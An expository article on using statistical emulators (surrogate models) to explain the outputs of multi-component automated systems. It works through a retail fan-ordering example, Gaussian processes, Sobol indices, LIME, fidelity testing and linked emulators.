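# Explaining an automated system's output with surrogate models of its parts

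## Systems built from many parts, and the models used to question them

An emulator, also called a surrogate model, is a statistical model that predicts how another system would respond and takes little computation to run. People use emulators when the system itself is too slow or too complex to study directly. Engineers routinely use them in place of computationally demanding simulations, such as those of airflow. Some researchers have proposed also using emulators to explain automated decisions produced by many connected programs and models, where no single person understands the whole system.

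A retailer's automated buying system has several parts. One program forecasts how many units of a product customers will want, and another forecasts what suppliers can deliver and when. A stock program weighs those forecasts against the cost of storage, and an ordering program sends the purchase orders. Companies that match drivers to riders use similar chains of programs. Each part is a component, meaning anything in a system whose inputs and outputs someone can record or change, whether a service, a hand-written rule, a trained model, or a part inside a neural network.

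Suppose the system usually orders 400 desk fans a week, but one Monday in November it orders 8,200, and an operator asks why. A simple stock rule sets the order. It adds one spare week to the forecast delivery time in weeks, multiplies the total by the forecast weekly demand, and subtracts the fans already in the warehouse. In a normal week, forecast demand is 400 fans, forecast delivery time is two weeks, and the warehouse holds 800 fans, so the order is 400 × 3 − 800 = 400. That Monday, the forecasts were 1,000 fans and eight weeks, so the order was 1,000 × 9 − 800 = 8,200.

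A counterfactual is the output the system would have produced if one specific thing had been different. The order would have been 2,800 with the usual demand forecast, or 2,200 with the usual delivery time. These numbers are executed counterfactuals if the operator gets them by changing the real system and running it again, and predictions if they come from an emulator.

The operator may also want an attribution, a score for how much each input, component or step contributed to the output. Starting from a normal week, the higher demand forecast alone adds 1,800 fans and the longer delivery time alone adds 2,400. These add up to 4,200, but the total increase is 7,800. The other 3,600 appear only because both forecasts rose at once. Any attribution needs a rule for dividing those 3,600, and different rules give different scores.

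### Nobody's job to understand the whole

Because of how engineers build them, real buying systems rarely give an operator so clear a view. Under separation of concerns, engineers split a large task into smaller ones, give each to a small team, and join the results. In *AI for Science*, Lawrence and Lillicrap (2026) call this approach highly successful and tuned to the limits of human bandwidth, but say the whole system remains hard to understand.

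*Auto AI* (Lawrence, 2021), a talk at a Turing Institute event, draws on the earlier work of Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, on Amazon's supply chain. Amazon's website originally ran on a single code base called Obidos. By the early 2000s the company was struggling to maintain it, and in 2006 it phased Obidos out in favour of separate services that call one another over a network. In this design, one team often owns each service. The talk's notes also describe what Lawrence calls the "L4 to Q4 problem", in which a graduate engineer (level 4 in Amazon's grades) makes a change that does damage, and the company finds out only when the fourth-quarter results arrive.

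Trained models tie the parts together more tightly than ordinary code does. Lawrence's example in a later lecture, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, is a driverless car whose cyclist detector depends on its road-surface detector. The cyclist detector adapts to the quirks of the road-surface detector, so improving the road-surface detector by every objective measure can still make the car worse at detecting cyclists, even if the team behind each detector passes its own tests.

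### Intellectual debt

The usual name for this condition is "intellectual debt", a term from Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, used it for what people take on when they accept answers that work without finding out why they work. A later book chapter, *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022), uses aspirin as its main example, since the drug dates from 1897 but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995.

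The name plays on technical debt, the long-term cost of hasty changes to software. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and for days millions of customers could not withdraw money or check their balances. Lawrence separates the two debts neatly. Technical debt is the inability to maintain a complex software system, and intellectual debt is the inability to explain it. A bank might keep its loan system in perfect running order and still be unable to give a customer the reasoning behind a refusal, which EU data-protection law is meant to secure. (A near relative is "cognitive debt", which Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, defines as the gap between a system's evolving structure and its team's shared understanding of it.)

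Zittrain starts with the individual trained model, which gives correct answers without a theory of why they are correct, so nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. For example, MIT students altered a photograph of a cat in ways no person would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence.

Lawrence accepts the term but thinks the lasting problem is how components interact after their teams have forgotten what each one was originally for and put it to new uses. He thinks analysts who know what a single model is for can already check it well enough. They can approximate it with a straight line near the case in question, change an input and watch the output, or assemble test sets for accuracy and fairness. When a model goes stale, its team should monitor and retrain it, which he counts as maintenance and so closer to technical debt.

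The two are closer than this suggests. Zittrain's chapter also warns that intellectual debt builds up where systems "bump into each other". Its best example is from 2011, when two Amazon sellers were offering a used biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the second seller's software set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% with each round of repricing. At that rate, a book that began at $50 would pass $1.7 million after about 44 rounds. Each rule is a single multiplication, so tools for interpreting individual models would not have helped, which is a good argument for Lawrence's emphasis.

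The cat classified as guacamole is a good argument against it, because that classifier was working alone and its high accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reveal the problem. Lawrence's tools for single models also all work from outside, by comparing inputs with outputs. They can show that a model is accurate or fair on the cases tried, but it is much less clear that they can show how it reached an answer.

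### An emulator for each question

Lawrence's remedy, which he set out in talks around 2020 and 2021, was to build models of the system's component models. The system's behaviour amounts to one enormous joint probability distribution over all the quantities it records, such as sales, forecasts, stock levels and orders. Each component is a conditional piece of that distribution, $p(y_i \mid y_j)$, the distribution of some quantities $y_i$ given others $y_j$. Where the component is a fixed rule, like the stock formula for fans, the conditional distribution reduces to an ordinary function. An accurate emulator of the full joint distribution would be far too complicated, so current practice is to fit an emulator $s(y_i \mid y_j)$ to one conditional distribution at a time.

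A query is the specific question an emulator is built to answer, stated as which quantity it predicts from which others. For example, an emulator built for the query "Predict the order from the demand forecast and the delivery forecast" is no use for the query "Predict next quarter's storage bill from this week's sales."

Lawrence insists that an emulator must report its own uncertainty. Its answer will always be less certain than the system's own response, but it may be certain enough to act on. When it is not, the operator can run the original system. If an emulator of the buying system estimated the counterfactual order at 2,800 fans, give or take 100, that would answer the operator's question, but if the margin were 3,000, the operator would have reason to run the system again.

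There are too many possible queries for a team to build an emulator for each by hand. Each recorded quantity can be predicted, used to predict others, or left out. Ten quantities therefore allow 3^10 − 2^10 = 58,025 different queries (the subtraction removes those that predict nothing), and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Lawrence wanted software that would build the right emulator on demand, reuse earlier ones where possible, and chain emulators together to predict effects further downstream, a process he named deep emulation.

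Software can only do that if it has a record of which component feeds which. In *FIT Machine Learning Systems*, a talk on the same programme, Lawrence proposed that every service declare its inputs and outputs in a common language, because the engineers who maintain a system may not know which inputs affect its final decisions. His team at Amazon had released one such language, Milan, and Emukit, a package for building emulators. The whole effort was called AutoAI, by contrast with AutoML, the automatic training of individual models. *AutoAI* defines it as automating the monitoring and redeployment of models across an entire system, along with checks on how engineers have divided up the system.

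This was a research programme, not a tested product. Lawrence called the automatic deployment of emulators "highly ambitious" and noted that most work so far had emulated a single component. Milan and Emukit still needed to be tried together on real problems. He described another talk, *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, as "a call for help". The Cambridge AutoAI programme's publications include surveys of deployment problems, experiments with dataflow programming and a study of ice-sheet simulation, but none of their titles refers to an automatically built network of emulators.

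Lawrence's recent talks put more weight on who is accountable. *Agentic Security at Trent* (2026) argues that AI agents, which act on people's behalf as well as answer them, could reduce technical and intellectual debt but might create "agentic debt". This is the risk and burden of delegating work without clear limits on who or what may cause which action, on what evidence, and how it can be reversed. His suggested fix extends to agents the older demand that emulators state their uncertainty. Every subtask gets a time budget, after which the agent must finish with evidence, report that it does not know, or call in a human.

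In the agent-era lecture, Lawrence offers a practical test for intellectual debt. An organisation that cannot answer "what changed, why, and who approved it?" is accumulating such debt. He repeats, almost word for word, his older argument that existing tools suffice for single models, and he still describes the emulator plan as untested on real-world problems.

A related paper, Cabrera Jojoa's *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, presents a software library that writes every agent's actions and their results to a shared record, so that a short script can attribute each change in the environment to the agent that enabled it. The demonstration, a small grid world that agents explore and map, uses no emulator. Where a complete record exists, identifying the agent responsible for a change may not require one, but the record alone cannot show what would have happened under different conditions.

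### Two traditions with one word

The literature on "surrogate models" is confusing because two groups of researchers use the phrase for different things. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two uses in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* and observe that the two fields have developed largely separately.

Engineers build emulators for speed. They run a slow simulator a limited number of times, fit a model to the results, and then query the model as often as they like. They want accurate predictions, often with a reliable error estimate, and will accept a model that nobody can interpret. Palar and colleagues warn that such an emulator can make the system harder to understand, because it adds another layer of assumptions between the inputs and the system's behaviour.

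In explainable machine learning, a surrogate usually means an emulator simple enough to read directly, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. As *Concept Tree* (2019) describes it, TREPAN queries an opaque classifier and fits a decision tree to its answers rather than to the true labels. The tree is then used to explain the decisions, which the classifier still makes. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved on this method by choosing new cases to query as the tree grew. They tested it on a model of diabetes risk and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Their trees were more accurate than those of several rival methods, and people in a user study found them at least as easy to interpret.

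Lawrence's proposal uses methods from engineering to serve the purpose of explainability research, and it inherits a problem with fidelity from each field.

Fidelity is how closely an emulator's predictions match the system's responses on cases not used to fit the emulator. For the buying system, an analyst might fit an emulator to two years of orders and compare its predictions with the third year's orders. If the output is a category, such as "order" or "don't order", fidelity can be the share of cases on which the two agree. As in engineering, surrogates tend to lose accuracy outside the range of the data used to fit them. An emulator can therefore match the system well on three years of ordinary weeks and still be badly wrong about the strange outputs people ask about, such as the 8,200 fans that Monday.

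*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between decision processes. High external fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity, which undercuts Bastani and colleagues' reasoning that a tree which approximates a model well also mirrors the computation inside it. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, make a similar complaint about engineering practice, where several emulators can reach identical accuracy while relying on quite different internal logic. If the fan factory has closed every November on record, an emulator that predicts orders from the delivery forecast and one that predicts them from the calendar may do equally well, but they would give the operator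 contradictory explanations.

### Three meanings of "why"

How much this matters depends on what the operator meant by the question. The operator may have wanted to know which input mattered. For example, a school may have bought 3,000 fans in October and pushed up the demand forecast. A counterfactual forecast without that purchase would show whether it did, and nobody would have to know how the forecasting model works. An emulator with high fidelity in that range could produce this forecast with little computation.

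It is harder to determine which component was responsible. The sales data were correct, since the school did buy the fans. The demand model may have mistaken a single purchase for a trend, the supply model may have overestimated the delay, or the stock rule may have needed an upper limit. To find out, someone has to change one component while holding the others fixed, and the separate effects may not sum to the total, as the leftover 3,600 fans show. Calculation also can't fully settle the question, because both forecasts could have met their specifications. Responsibility would then depend on what the company thinks the stock team should have anticipated.

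The operator might instead want to know what reasoning took place inside a component. Lawrence and Lillicrap distinguish operational understanding, the ability to use a thing safely and know when it fails, from mechanistic understanding, an interpretable causal story about it. Emulators fitted to inputs and outputs are suited to the operational kind. Suppose the supply forecast comes from a language model that reads suppliers' emails, and it forecast a delay of eight weeks from an email about a factory closure. It might have worked out the delay from the dates in the email, or it might have learned that the word "closure" tends to go with long delays. If both methods give the same forecast for every email tried so far, an emulator fitted to those emails will be the same in either case, and the difference will show only when a supplier writes that a closure has been cancelled.

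## How an emulator is built to answer one question

An emulator that learns only from the supply model's inputs and outputs can answer simple questions, such as how large the order would have been with a shorter delivery forecast, but it cannot show how the model processed an email about a factory closure. Statisticians have an established routine for building one. The analyst states the question, chooses a modest number of runs of the real system, fits the emulator to them, and tests it on further runs before querying it. If the emulator's answer is too uncertain to use, the analyst runs the real system instead.

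### Stating the question and choosing the runs

The operator's question about the fans is a conditional distribution, $p(\text{order} \mid \text{demand forecast, delivery forecast})$, which doesn't include the stock level. With 800 fans in the warehouse, forecasts of 1,000 fans and eight weeks always produce an order of 8,200. If the stock can be anywhere between 700 and 900, the same forecasts can produce any order from 8,100 to 8,300. The emulator then has to predict a spread of orders, even though the stock rule contains no randomness. The width of the spread depends on how the stock level varies, so the analyst must decide whether to hold each omitted quantity fixed or let it vary, and over what range.

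The analyst also has to decide where the data will come from. Logs of past weeks are easy to obtain, but they only record what has tended to happen together. If suppliers have always been slow in the weeks when customers were buying heavily, an emulator that predicts orders from the delivery forecast alone will mix the effect of high demand into its estimate of the effect of slow delivery. It may predict next week's order quite well and still give a bad estimate of what the order would have been if delivery had been quicker. To estimate that, someone has to set the inputs deliberately, on a copy of the system that sends no purchase orders. Lawrence's plan takes this approach, since it fits each emulator to simulated output from the component.

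Each run takes time, so the analyst's choice of runs matters. A grid with five values of each input needs 25 runs for two inputs, but about 244 million for twelve. The usual alternative is a Latin hypercube, which Palar and colleagues describe as dividing each input's range into equally probable intervals and placing exactly one run in each. Five runs of the buying system might pair demand forecasts of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 fans with delivery times of 5, 9, 1, 7 and 3 weeks. These runs cover five levels of both inputs, and five runs would also cover five levels of each of twelve inputs.

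The rule alone doesn't guarantee a good design. Pairing the same demand forecasts with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 weeks also satisfies it, but demand and delivery time would then rise together, and no model could separate their effects. Better designs spread the points as far apart as possible or minimise the correlation between inputs. A modeller can also start with a small design and add runs one at a time, each where the current emulator is least certain.

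### Fitting a Gaussian process

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009) define an emulator as a stochastic process that represents the simulator. Anyone could in principle read the simulator's code, but it is so complex that they treat its output as an unknown function. The most common choice of process is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It needs a mean, here zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs $x$ and $x'$. The squared-exponential kernel is

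$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output before anyone has run the system. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs are nearly unrelated.

Suppose the analyst has made $n$ runs without noise. At a new input $x_*$, the emulator's prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* give the formulas, from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, which for a single new input are

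$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top K^{-1} f, \qquad s^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*.$$

The column $f$ holds the $n$ recorded outputs. $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between every pair of runs, and $K^{-1}$ is its inverse. The column $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new input and each run, and $\top$ turns that column into a row. The mean is therefore a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, in which nearby runs usually get the largest weights. Before any runs, the variance is $k(x_*,x_*) = \sigma^2$. The runs reduce it by an amount that depends on how close they are to the new input. If the system is noisy, the analyst adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$.

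For example, suppose the system was run twice and returned 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at $x=2$. Set $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1$. The kernel value between the two runs is $e^{-2} = 0.135$. To predict the output at $x=1$, which is one unit from each run, both entries of $k_*$ are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, so each run gets a weight of $0.607/1.135 = 0.534$. The predicted mean is $0.534 \times 1 + 0.534 \times 0 = 0.53$. The variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.607 \times 0.534 = 0.352$, so the standard deviation is 0.59.

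At $x=4$ the mean is $-0.02$ and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost exactly what it was before any runs, so the runs provide almost no information about the output there. An operator willing to accept a standard deviation of 0.6 would use the emulator's prediction at $x=1$ and run the real system at $x=4$. Adding that run to the data would also reduce the standard deviation nearby, from 0.79 to 0.59 at $x=3$.

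This property makes Gaussian processes attractive for Lawrence's scheme, but it is weaker than it looks. The variance formula does not include the recorded outputs $f$, so for a given kernel, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs are. A system that jumps wildly between $x=0$ and $x=2$ gets the same error bars as a smooth one. The error bars therefore depend heavily on the kernel's length scale. With the same two runs, raising $\ell$ from 1 to 3 lowers the standard deviation from 0.59 to 0.08 at $x=1$ and from 0.99 to 0.46 at $x=4$.

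Analysts usually choose the length scale that makes the recorded outputs most probable. This can produce a bad fit when there are many such settings and few runs. In an aircraft study with 17 alternative electrical layouts and 300 runs, a full set of kernel settings for the layouts would probably have fit badly, so Saves and colleagues used a simplified version that compresses the inputs first.

Other models can do the same job, sometimes better. *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (Angione, Silverman and Yaneske, 2020) compares nine methods on a simulation of social care in the UK. In most scenarios, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (large sets of small decision trees, each correcting the last) predicted the simulation better than Gaussian processes. Neural networks were the most accurate when trained on many runs, though they took longer to train. O'Hagan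 objected in 2006 that neural networks do not allow for enough uncertainty about the simulator. Angione and colleagues reply that networks have improved since then, which is true, but comparing accuracy and training time does not really answer the objection.

### Reading off the answers

The simplest query is a what-if question. The analyst enters the changed inputs and reads off the emulator's mean and standard deviation for the output, as at $x=1$ above.

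Often the operator cares more about a contrast, meaning how much the output would differ between two cases. An emulator can estimate this difference fairly precisely even when its prediction for each case is uncertain, provided the kernel correctly describes how smooth the system is. In the toy emulator, the predicted mean is 0.53 at $x=1$ and 0.40 at $x=1.2$, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.56, both much larger than the difference of 0.14. But if the prediction is too high at $x=1$, it is almost certainly too high at $x=1.2$ as well, so the two errors mostly cancel. The full version of the variance formula also gives the covariance between predictions, here 0.332, so the variance of the difference is $0.352 + 0.319 - 2 \times 0.332$, or about 0.0065. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.08, whereas treating the two errors as independent would give 0.82.

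A sweep repeats the what-if across a range of values for one input. With delivery time fixed at two weeks, the fan order rises by three fans for each extra fan of forecast demand, and with it fixed at eight weeks, the order rises by nine. Analysts often plot only the average of these lines, called a partial dependence plot. If the two delivery times are equally common, the average has a slope of six, which is wrong for both. Palar and colleagues recommend plotting the individual lines as well, since differences in slope show that the inputs interact. They also warn that when inputs are correlated, a sweep may include combinations that never occur, where the emulator has no data to support its output.

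For a summary over all conditions, the standard tool is a Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that comes from a given input. For input $x_i$ it is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}.$$

$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_i]$ is the average output when $x_i$ is fixed at a given value and the other inputs vary. The numerator measures how much that average changes with $x_i$. The shares add up properly only if the inputs are independent.

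The stock rule makes a small example. Let forecast demand be 400 or 1,000 fans and delivery time two or eight weeks, with each value equally likely and 800 fans in stock. The four possible orders are 400, 2,200, 2,800 and 8,200, with a mean of 3,400 and a variance of 8,460,000. The average order is 1,600 when demand is 400 and 5,200 when it is 1,000. Each is 1,800 from the mean, so the variance of these averages is $1{,}800^2 = 3{,}240{,}000$ and the index for demand is 0.38. The averages for the two delivery times are 1,300 and 5,500, which gives an index of $2{,}100^2 / 8{,}460{,}000 = 0.52$. The remaining 0.10 belongs to the interaction, the same one that left 3,600 fans unassigned on that Monday in November. A total Sobol index counts every interaction an input takes part in, so the totals are 0.48 for demand and 0.62 for delivery time, which add up to more than 1. (Shapley values, which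 average over the orders in which inputs could change, split the interaction instead.)

Suppose the eight-week delay happens in only one week out of fifty. The index for demand rises to 0.68 and the index for delivery time falls to 0.27, even though the stock rule is unchanged. A Sobol index describes a system under an assumed range of conditions, so an operator who wants to know about one particular Monday needs a what-if or a contrast instead. The stock rule is quick enough to compute that these indices can be calculated without an emulator. For a slow system with a dozen inputs, estimating the indices can take thousands of evaluations, so analysts run them on the emulator.

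### Surrogates that a person can read

A Gaussian process can predict a system's output, but people can't see what the system does by looking at the Gaussian process's weights. A readable surrogate is somewhat less flexible, but a person can follow it. A global surrogate covers the system's whole range of behaviour, as do the decision trees produced by TREPAN and by Bastani and colleagues.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, built such a tree for unmanned boats. For each of 5,056 moments in ten simulated missions, they recorded five facts about the boat's state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. From these, the tree predicted which of six behaviours the boat was showing, including surveying, holding position and avoiding an obstacle. With at most 15 end points, it was right 89.8% of the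 time, almost as often as a less readable neural network (89.9%). In a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right on 99% of 1,331 moments. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others in simulation.

The errors matter more than the percentages suggest, because the software turns each prediction into an English sentence. In one case, a boat was already surveying an area, but the tree predicted that it was in transit. The operator therefore received a fluent but false explanation that the boat was moving towards the area to survey it. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the boat's software used an internal state that their five facts did not include. If so, a better-fitting tree would not have fixed the error, because the query left out something the decision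 depended on.

Shapley values computed for the tree's predictions did not always match the facts the tree had used. For one correct prediction of surveying, the tree had used a single fact, while the Shapley values also gave weight to two others. Even when people can read a surrogate, they still have to decide what counts as a reason.

A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one decision. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It makes many slightly altered copies of the input in question, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Palar and colleagues write the objective as

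$$\arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(\hat f, g, \pi_x) + \psi(g).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model to explain, $g$ is a candidate from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the input $x$. $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $\hat f$ under those weights. In a linear fit, $L$ is usually the weighted sum of squared differences over the altered copies $z$ of $x$, $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(\hat f(z) - g(z))^2$. The last term, $\psi(g)$, penalises complexity, for instance by increasing with the number of input variables $g$ uses.

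With a very narrow neighbourhood around the Monday order, LIME would give slopes of about nine fans per unit of forecast demand and 1,000 fans per week of delivery time. These slopes are correct for small changes, but the same line predicts an order of −3,200 fans for a normal week, when the true figure is 400. With a neighbourhood wide enough to count all four combinations from the Sobol example equally, the slopes become six and 700, and the line misses the Monday order by 900 fans. Neither setting is a mistake, but an operator who sees only the slopes cannot tell which neighbourhood they describe.

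Palar and colleagues note that LIME's results are sensitive to the weighting, the way it makes its altered copies, and the form of the simple model. Theorists have also proved limits on what such fits can recover. In their comparison of explanation methods, Palar and colleagues rate LIME easy to interpret and quick to compute but low in accuracy. In their setting, $\hat f$ is usually itself an emulator of a slow simulator, so LIME produces a surrogate of a surrogate, and errors in either can mislead the reader.

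### Testing an emulator before using it

The basic test of an emulator is how closely it predicts runs that were not used to fit it. When runs take too much computation to set some aside, the analyst can leave out one at a time, refit the emulator, and predict the missing run. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022), a software guide, gives this as the default when the user supplies no separate test runs.

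The emulator's stated uncertainty also needs testing, particularly if the analyst uses it to decide when to run the real system again. For each test run, the analyst divides the prediction error by the emulator's standard deviation. If the errors are roughly normal, about 95% of these standardised errors should lie between −2 and 2. If the real system returned 2.5 at $x=1$ in the toy case, the standardised error would be $(2.5 - 0.53)/0.59 = 3.3$, well outside that range. *Understanding Hormonal Crosstalk in Arabidopsis Root Development via Emulation and History Matching* (2018), a study of plant roots, treats large values as grounds for rejecting an emulator, or as a sign that the system behaves so erratically that it needs many more runs.

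*Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (2015) checks an emulator of a humanitarian relief model by counting how many test results fall inside the emulator's intervals. If only 80 of 100 results fall inside the 95% intervals, the emulator is overconfident. Plotting the errors against each input, unlike averaging them, can then show which input values the emulator handles badly.

Emulators of random systems are harder to test, because a surprising result may be due to chance. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) gives an example in which two emulators of the same type were trained on different sets of runs from one random simulator. For one emulator, the simulator's true mean often lay outside the 95% interval for that mean. The usual remedy is to repeat each run several times, so that the analyst can separate the system's randomness from the emulator's uncertainty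 about the mean.

How strict these tests should be depends on how the emulator is used. The hmer guide covers history matching, in which scientists use an emulator to discard simulator settings that could not have produced the observed data. Keeping a bad setting does little harm, since later, more accurate emulators will probably discard it, but the guide treats discarding a good one as a concern. Similarly, when an emulator is used to explain decisions, overstating its uncertainty wastes a run of the real system, but understating it can leave the operator with a wrong explanation and no reason to check it.

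### An aircraft and a model city

Saves and colleagues applied the whole routine to two simulators, with very different results. The first simulates DRAGON, a design for a 150-passenger hybrid-electric airliner. The question was how much fuel the aircraft would burn, given ten continuous design variables, one of 17 electrical layouts, and one of two engine positions. Simulating 1,000 designs from a Latin hypercube took about two days, at two to five minutes each. A Gaussian process trained on 300 of them predicted the fuel burn of the other 700 with an error of 1.42%.

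In this emulator, fan pressure ratio and wing sweep mattered most, while four of the twelve inputs together accounted for less than 1% of the explained importance. Sweeping the wings back reduced fuel use up to about 30 degrees and increased it beyond that. The researchers refitted the emulator on 100 random subsamples of the runs to see how stable the importance scores were. They said some of the small wiggles in the plots were probably artefacts of the emulator.

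Saves and colleagues concluded that electrical layouts 10 (eight motors with four generators) and 15 (twelve motors with six) looked best for saving fuel. A separate analysis showed that the emulator's uncertainty was notably high for five layouts, including these two and layout 1, the baseline for comparison. They recommend further runs for all five. Without those runs, the finding about layouts is much less certain than the finding about wing sweep, and the overall error of 1.42% does not reflect that difference.

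Their second simulator was Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents of different types live on a grid and move when too many of their neighbours differ from them. It has five inputs, including how crowded the grid is and how intolerant the residents are. The researchers ran 200 settings five times each to average out the randomness. They trained 16 kinds of emulator on 50 of the settings and tested them on the other 150. The two tasks were to predict whether the residents would ever settle down and to predict "sparsity", roughly the ratio of different neighbours and empty cells to similar neighbours. These are the results for six of the 16 emulators.

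| Emulator | Typical error on sparsity | Score for predicting settlement (1 is perfect) | Miscalibration (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pre-trained neural network for tables) | 4.31 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic formula | 6.35 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 6.86 | 0.83 | 4.13 |
| Gaussian process | 8.22 | 0.87 | 3.14 |
| Linear formula | 8.56 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

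Average sparsity across the runs was about 7.6, so even the best emulator's typical error was more than half the average value. Sparsity rises sharply when the grid is nearly empty, and a few such settings may account for much of the error. Still, it is hard to agree with the paper's conclusion that an emulator trained on so few runs "accurately reproduced segregation indices". The emulators were much better at predicting whether the residents would settle. The quadratic formula ranked second of the 16 emulators at predicting sparsity, which supports the researchers' advice to try simple, readable surrogates first.

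The last column matters most for Lawrence's plan. It gives the absolute value of the logarithm of the average ratio between an emulator's squared errors and its stated variances. If the logarithm is natural, the Gaussian process's value of 3.14 means that the two differ by a factor of about 23. Saves and colleagues report that the Gaussian process was overconfident, which would make its typical errors nearly five times its stated standard deviations. A few terrible predictions alone could produce that average, but an operator who relied on this emulator's error bars to decide when to run the real simulator would still have accepted answers that deserved checking. Nearest neighbours, by contrast, predicted poorly but had roughly correct error bars.

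To see whether the emulators gave the same explanations, the researchers then compared each pair by how Shapley values ranked their inputs. The 16 emulators fell into two groups. In one, intolerance dominated the prediction of settlement, and crowding dominated the prediction of sparsity. In the other, inputs with little average effect, such as the size of the grid, also appeared to matter. Saves and colleagues conclude that the explanations mostly describe the emulators and not Schelling's model.

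This disagreement may be less worrying than it seems, because much of it came from emulators that an analyst would already have rejected for poor accuracy. The six emulators in the first camp (the Gaussian process, a close relative of it, the linear and quadratic formulas, the random forest and TabPFN) were all among the eight most accurate on sparsity and the seven most accurate on settlement. Emulators that made similar predictions also tended to give similar explanations, with a correlation of about 0.85 on one pair of measures and positive correlations on all the others. Saves and colleagues propose using agreement as a second filter, arguing that several different kinds of accurate model are unlikely to share the same artefact. This is sensible, but all 16 emulators were trained on the same 50 settings, so a gap in those settings could bias them all in the same direction.

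The direct test would be to compute the Shapley values on the simulator itself. Saves and colleagues did not attempt it, because one explanation can take thousands of runs. At two minutes a run, 2,000 runs of the aircraft simulator would take almost three days. Checking a single predicted counterfactual would take only one more run of the aircraft simulator, or five of the segregation model.

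## Following a cause through a chain of components

An emulator of the whole buying system could show that the Monday order depended on both forecasts. The operator would then want to examine the sales figures and emails behind those forecasts. Suppose each team can explain its own component perfectly. The demand team reports that the school's purchase added 500 fans to the weekly demand forecast and that a warm autumn added 100. The supply team reports that an email about a factory closure added five weeks to the delivery forecast and that a port strike added one. Even with both reports, the operator doesn't know how much the school's purchase added to the order.

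Under the stock rule, the school's 500 fans account for 1,500 of the fans ordered when delivery takes two weeks and 4,500 when it takes eight. The demand team can't tell which figure is right, because that depends on another team's component.

*Explainable AI for business decision-making* (Lopardo, 2021) describes further difficulties in systems that combine several models with hand-written rules. Two models may share an input and give it conflicting importance. Rules create sudden jumps, so two nearly identical forecasts can lead to quite different decisions. Rules also make parts of a model's range irrelevant. If the company never buys from suppliers more than twelve weeks away, an explanation based on how the supply model behaves at twenty weeks covers cases that never affect an order.

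### Linking the emulators

An analyst can emulate a chain in two ways. A composite emulator predicts the final output from the first inputs without modeling the steps in between. A linked emulator consists of one emulator per component, each feeding its output to the next. Linking keeps the intermediate quantities visible, and a team that changes its component has to refit only that component's emulator.

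The hard part is carrying the uncertainty forward, since the first emulator produces a distribution and the second expects a number. The analyst could draw a random value from the first emulator, feed it to the second, draw a value from that, and repeat this thousands of times. Kyzyurova, Berger and Wolpert (2018), in *Coupling computer models through linking their statistical emulators*, derived formulas for Gaussian processes that give the mean and variance of the result directly. Ming and Guillas (2019), in *Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels*, split the variance into two parts:

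$$\sigma_L^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_g(W)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_g^2(W)\big].$$

Here $W$ is the uncertain output of the first emulator, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the mean and variance that the second emulator gives for a known input. The first term measures how much the second emulator's prediction varies because its input is uncertain. The second term is that emulator's own uncertainty, averaged over the inputs it might receive.

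Suppose a simpler ordering program orders about 1.2 fans for each fan of forecast demand. The emulator of the forecast has a standard deviation of 5 fans. The emulator of the ordering program has a slope of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3 fans of its own. The first term is $(1.2 \times 5)^2 = 36$ and the second is $3^2 = 9$, so the total variance is 45 and the standard deviation is about 6.7 fans. The forecast accounts for 36/45, or 80%, of the variance. Halving the forecast emulator's standard deviation would reduce the total variance to 18, while halving the ordering emulator's would only reduce it to about 38, so the analyst should spend the next run on the forecasting model.

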